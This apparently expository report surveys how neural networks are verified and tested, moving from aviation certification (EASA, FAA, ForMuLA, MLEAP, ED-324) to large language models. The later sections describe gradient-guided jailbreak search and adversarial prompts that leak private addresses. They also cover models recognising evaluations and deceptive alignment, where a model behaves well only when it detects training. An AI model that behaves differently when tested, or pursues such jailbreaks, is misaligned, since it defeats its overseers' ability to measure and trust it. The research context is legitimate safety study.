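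The remark makes more sense as a comparison of how much each method covers. On a large network, a verifier can usually cover only small regions around chosen inputs, though it checks every point in them. Random tests can sample from all the conditions of use but check only the sampled points.

"Not sound" also needs care. Clean tests cannot prove that no failure exists, but they can justify a bound on the failure probability.

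### EASA's guidance and rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first concept paper on machine learning in 2021 and a second issue in 2024. Both centre on "learning assurance", systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, applicants must test the network on independent data that reflect real operation and show that moving it from the training computer to the aircraft does not degrade it. If the onboard platform changes later, they must work out which parts of the assessment to repeat.

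Applicants must also provide a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on its development data. The evidence typically combines extensive testing with theoretical analysis, which can include robustness guarantees, so statistical and formal results can support the same objective.

Ducoffe and colleagues, who verified the Airbus stress networks, say that EASA's first concept paper advocates formal methods as a means of compliance, an accepted way to show that a product meets a requirement. The second issue is more tentative. EASA describes it as a usable set of objectives but not definitive guidance, and expects research, certification projects and industry standards to complete the means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues still list formal methods among the techniques EASA is exploring.

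EASA will also initially exclude machine learning from functions at design assurance levels A and B, and accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety.

EASA is also developing formal rules. In November 2025, it responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, these form a general framework, which a second proposal will link to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA released a third issue of its concept paper for comment, extending it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026).

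For a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the evidence that AI assurance should include. The list covers requirements, data quality, verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring, control of system versions and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. A proof or a statistical bound could help with verification, but it would not address most of the list.

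### ForMuLA: verifying a bearing-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial network in a project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and maintenance staff use the result on the ground. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists the properties checked:

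- Stability: small disturbances around the training data should not change the estimate much.
- Robustness: the network should behave acceptably near the limits of its operating domain.
- Monotonicity: the estimate should move in only one direction as a given input rises. For example, a stronger sign of wear should never lengthen the estimated life.

The running example is monotonic in x1. In the formulas for the four quarters of the square, y rises by 2, 1, 1 or 0 for each unit of x1, so y never falls as x1 increases. This reasoning covers every pair of inputs that differ only in x1, whereas a test would compare one pair at a time.

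ForMuLA used statistical methods alongside the proofs, partly to check the quality of the data. EASA concluded that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key certification objectives. The tools' main weakness was scalability, and EASA called for more research on networks with high-dimensional inputs.

The bearing network itself is no longer hard to verify. It became the competition benchmark on which nnenum solved every problem in 2026.

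### MLEAP: three aviation uses

EASA had launched a broader study, MLEAP, in May 2022, and planned to use ForMuLA's results in it. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the study over two years. The final report, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, appeared in May 2024. It examined three uses:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong
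- finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
- replacing the ACAS Xu tables with a network

The table gives some of the report's ratings of each type of method. The report's "empirical" methods include field trials, benchmarks and expert judgement of outputs.

| Task | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the stability of a trained network | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
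| Exploring corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistics |
| Checking whether a system can reach given states | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Scaling to large problems | Needs human work | Possible through sampling | Possible locally |

These ratings are judgements made in advance, so they are weaker evidence than experimental results. They also differ from the ISO/IEC draft on the third task, which matters when a network controls a moving vehicle. Galibert and colleagues reject sampling for this task because it needs strong guarantees. The draft allows sampling if the network has few outputs and developers test enough sequences of actions, but warns that it can miss the sequences that lead to the states in question.

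In the experiments on generalisation, the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Developers of deep networks may therefore have no useful theoretical bound to offer EASA and have to rely more on testing. Test accuracy also has a weakness, because a network that scores 95% could make all its errors on one type of damage.

The study found that most robustness and stability properties can be verified only locally, except in some cases with few inputs. It therefore recommends combining methods to cover more of the input space. This agrees with the ISO/IEC series, but the two are not independent, because Numalis, which specialises in formal methods for AI, also edits ISO/IEC's work on AI robustness, according to project slides published by EASA.

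EASA and ISO/IEC also use different terminology. Galibert and colleagues point out that EASA uses "robustness" for adverse inputs and "stability" for regular ones, while ISO/IEC tend to call both "robustness". Applicants who use the ISO/IEC standards may have to relabel their results for EASA.

### A joint standard and the American approach

Both authorities accept DO-178C for conventional software, so a developer can follow the same standard in Europe and the United States. Since 2019 a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been preparing a counterpart for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It covers the whole development process, from collecting data to checking that the network performs as intended within the complete system. The first edition will cover only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and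 only up to level C.

Progress has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications before setting general rules. For each new type of system, the FAA and the applicant agree on a means of compliance in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example, a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot makes the decision and a failure would have little effect. The company described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the training process, and supplied test results.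 The FAA approved the means of compliance but did not lower the assurance requirements.

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the deployed network and provide evidence for each:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended domain
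- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Sampling can give the expected error and the confidence, and a verifier or a Lipschitz bound can put an upper limit on the sensitivity. Neither approach covers the whole list. EASA's main concern about ED-324 is that the standard be ready in time for EASA's own rules.

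The FAA and EASA work together. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA was part of the group that helped develop EASA's 2025 proposal.

### Where a proof could count most

Cofer has suggested where approvals could begin. At level D, developers would test the network against its requirements and describe its domain, data and basic design, but would not need to provide a proof. Simple networks with a few numerical inputs in fixed ranges could qualify for functions up to level A. Their developers would have to complete the full learning-assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour through formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Level A is beyond both EASA's initial limits and the first edition of ED-324, which stop at level C.

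Dense testing can come close to a proof when a network has few inputs. In the running example, a grid with a spacing of 0.001 has about four million points, and every possible input is within 0.0005 of a grid point. Since y changes at most twice as fast as the inputs, testing the whole grid shows that y never exceeds 2.001. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, even 1,000 values per input give 10^15 points. At a million tests per second, testing them all would take about 32 years.

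## What can each method say about a large language model?

Testing a network on a grid of points is feasible with two inputs but takes decades with five, and a large language model has vastly more. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the response is complete. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are more than 10^93 possible 20-token prompts.

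Local robustness assumes that inputs close together should get the same answer, but text has no natural small change. Tokens with consecutive numbers are no more alike than any other two, and inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The same prompt can also produce different responses, so even a single prompt has a failure probability. Nobody has a formula for a harmful response, so researchers use an automatic judge, such as a program that looks for leaked email addresses or a classifier that scores toxicity. Any guarantee then covers only what the judge can detect.

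### Proofs about transformers and text classifiers

Nearly all large language models are transformers. The vision transformers that were so hard to verify in the 2026 competition have at most 76,000 parameters. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion, nearly a million times as many.

In safeNLP, the competition's text benchmark, a separate transformer language model converts each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers, which a small classifier takes as input. The verifier analyses only the classifier, not the transformer. A classifier like this could screen messages before they reach a chatbot, but the proof would not cover the chatbot's replies.

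Optimisation can still find failures in large models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a response the developers trained the model to refuse. The gradient shows how to adjust continuous values, but an attacker has to replace whole tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that Wu and Hilton (2024) adapt in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them on the model and keeps the best. A failed search is little evidence that no jailbreak exists, because relaxations are too loose or too slow at this size to give a useful bound on the worst case.

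### Explanations that shorten a proof

A verifier may not need a long search if someone can explain how the network works. In the running example, both neurons have positive output weights, so y is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards. A convex function on a square reaches its maximum at a corner. The values at the four corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so y is at most 2. With 300 such neurons in the hidden layer, the same argument would still take four evaluations, instead of a search through up to 2^300 patterns.

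*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) applied this idea to small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. The verifier uses a model's weights and a researcher's explanation of how the model works to compute a lower bound on the model's accuracy. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), more faithful explanations give tighter bounds and shorter proofs, so the bound also measures the explanation's quality.

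Where an explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues found that these leftover errors compound and have no structure for a proof to exploit, which they call a key obstacle. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour, but the result would no longer be a proof. Their transformers had a single layer and lacked some standard components of larger transformers.

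### Certain bounds for a single prompt

A verifier can handle 70 billion parameters if the question is narrow enough. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, fix the prompt and bound the probability that the response passes an automatic judge. Their tool sorts possible responses, much as PV sorts boxes of inputs:

1. Start with an empty response, which has probability 1 and is undecided.
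2. Take the most probable undecided text. If it is incomplete, run the model once and add every possible next token. If it is complete, let the judge mark it as passing or failing.
3. Update the bounds. The probability of passing is at least the total for the passing responses, and at most 1 minus the total for the failing ones.
4. Repeat until every undecided text is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or the budget runs out.

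Suppose a prompt asks for a private email address. The first token is "No" with probability 0.6, "Sure" with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.1. After "No" the response ends with probability 0.9, so responses with total probability 0.54 pass. After "Sure" the address follows with probability 0.8, so responses with total probability 0.24 fail, whatever comes next. Three runs of the model therefore show that the probability of passing is between 0.54 and 0.76.

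Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below 0.9 and safe otherwise. The table gives their results for 300 prompts that combine a provocative text to continue with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. The judge is a toxicity classifier.

| Model | Parameters | Average bounds on passing | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 68–91% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
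| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 3–32% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.4–39% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 57–79% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2–24% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. Within the same budget, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a tool that samples responses, but that tool also had to give bounds that hold with certainty, so it could count only the probability of the exact responses it had sampled. An ordinary statistical test is quicker. If at least four of ten random responses fail, a tester can be 98% confident that the failure rate is above 10%. Ten responses of up to 32 tokens take at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged between 447 and 595 runs on the three models with the largest number of risky prompts.

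BEAVER's bounds are also too wide to show that failures are rarer than one in a million, though they can show that a prompt often leads to failure. In the toxicity test, the upper and lower bounds were still 22 to 39 percentage points apart on average, because much of the probability is spread over a huge number of unlikely responses. Wadhwa and colleagues also limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, and there are many more possible responses at longer lengths.

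To reach conclusions about more than one prompt, they sampled prompts at random. In a privacy test, they called a prompt risky if it made the model reveal an address from a leaked collection more than 10% of the time. They found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky for each of the five models. The bounds for each prompt are certain, and the confidence level comes from sampling the prompts.

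The researchers also examined two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would miss these failures.

### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

A popular chatbot needs a lower failure rate than random tests can easily demonstrate. If it passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. At a billion requests a day, that bound still allows a million daily failures.

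Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change. In the running example with t = 1.98, suppose a tester draws x1 only from the range 0.9 to 1. About 10% of these inputs fail. This range covers a twentieth of the square, so the tester divides 10% by 20 and gets 0.5%, the true failure probability.

Wu and Hilton used this method on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular token highest when given random tokens from a stated source, such as Python code. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

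Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which needs no such input. QLD records the model's internal activity just before the final step and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, so 65,536 records give 4.3 billion combinations.

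Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD on average, and both were better than plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton describe a case where importance sampling would fail. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible. The probability of that hash is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

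Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. They also criticised Wu and Hilton's scoring, which adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Nobody would know these for a real rare failure.

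Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity. It did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. QLD could do better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit. All these results are estimates without a guaranteed upper bound and concern single tokens rather than whole responses.

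### Forecasting deployment from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests of full-sized models. For each query, they measure the probability that the response shows an unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

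Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Queries | Exponent | Highest probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% | measured |
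| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Predictions of the worst result were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. These predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts of how often a query would exceed a set probability were more accurate, typically off by a factor of six or seven.

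With errors this large, a forecast can help developers decide which behaviours to investigate, but it cannot show that failures will stay below a strict limit. The method also assumes that the queries a model receives in use come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, for example because attackers adapt to the model.

### Right once or right every time

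An average score can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compiles 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, which makes the exam a form of metamorphic testing.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Given several chances, all five succeeded on every group, so they lacked consistency rather than ability. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 20 in a row only 54% of the time. The lower figures matter more for an AI agent that carries out many steps unattended.

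None of these scores is a failure probability for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam around questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

### When a model recognises a test

Test results can show how reliable a model will be in use only if the model treats tests like real requests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to check whether models can tell the two apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline.

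Recognising a test distorts the results only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model fails on 1% of real requests, recognises 90% of tests and never fails on a test it recognises. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1%, and it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. If it passed them all, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. Running more tests would only estimate the 0.1% rate more precisely.

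In the extreme case, known as deceptive alignment, a model detects signs that it is in training and behaves well only there. To detect this, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to give every possible real input a nonzero probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output under it. This would need methods that can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example. BEAVER does not solve the problem, because its bounds apply to chosen prompts, and the model may detect that those are tests too.

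### Guaranteed safe AI

Even if nobody can verify a language model, it may be possible to verify the actions it proposes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the surroundings respond to the AI's outputs. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The result can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

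Suppose a language model sets the power of a heater in a chemical tank that must stay at or below 50 degrees. The tank is now between 19 and 21 degrees, and the world model assumes that each unit of power adds 2 to 3 degrees. Nine units give at most 48 degrees, so the verifier accepts that setting. Ten units could give 51, so it rejects that setting, even though the tank might reach only 45. The check does not depend on the language model's size. But if sunlight adds another 5 degrees that the world model omits, the approved setting could take the tank to 53.

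Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that gaps of this kind are unavoidable for the most serious threats, because proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander but did not prove that the spacecraft would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software. Dickson also argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a perfect proof, a buyer would struggle to confirm that the machine delivered is the one the proof describes.

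*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model must be correct but need not be exact, like the range of 2 to 3 degrees. To rule out infection by a virus, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, though this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. A monitor could compare predictions with measurements and switch to a simpler controller when they disagree. This would help with the sunlight if the monitor acted early enough. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

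A comment posted under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rejects the idea that anyone can build useful world models of this kind, and argues that a system with a real guarantee would not need a monitor. The monitor argument is weak because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still holds. The doubt about world models is harder to answer, because a range wide enough to be certain may be too wide to justify approving anything useful. Similarly, the interval bound of 4 in the running example is true but cannot prove that y is at most 3.

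The two sides largely agree about chatbots. The reply to Dickson concedes that the approach suits them poorly, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and recommends it instead for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dickson considers misinformation from chatbots especially hard to model, since nobody can predict what a reader will do with a response.

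### What cheaper proofs change

Computer-checked proofs have become much easier to produce since this debate began. The reply to Dickson cited AI systems whose success rate on one set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Kelly and colleagues list recent advances by language models, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Alpöge's 2026 formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They contrast these results with easy questions the same models can still get wrong.

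Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help much with world models and specifications before it became superhuman. Easier proofs do not settle that question. In the heater example, proving the 48-degree limit could take no effort, and the proof would still not account for sunlight.

The change matters most for software, where developers can often state a requirement without modelling the physical world, such as that a program never reads another program's memory. ARIA, a British government research agency that funds work on guaranteed safe AI, has moved in this direction. In November 2025, it explained that general-purpose AI had advanced faster than expected, so its programme would expand its verification tools instead of funding specialised AI systems to use them (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page records a further focus on cybersecurity from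 May 2026, and its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes tools for fleets of AI agents that produce formally verified work. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also supports verified software, but argues that it is no substitute for working on AI safety.

AI may also help with specifications. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes assistants that draft parts of a world model and look for surprising cases it handles wrongly, while people audit the result. Human review then becomes the bottleneck. If AI agents produce 1,000 proofs a day, each with its own specification, and reviewers can check only ten of them, nobody knows whether the other 990 proofs establish the right properties.

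Making proofs easier to write may help less with the networks themselves. A proof of a mathematical theorem can exploit some underlying structure, but a trained network may have no comparable structure, and proofs about it can grow exponentially. AI agents could search for explanations that allow compact proofs, but large models may not have any short enough to help.
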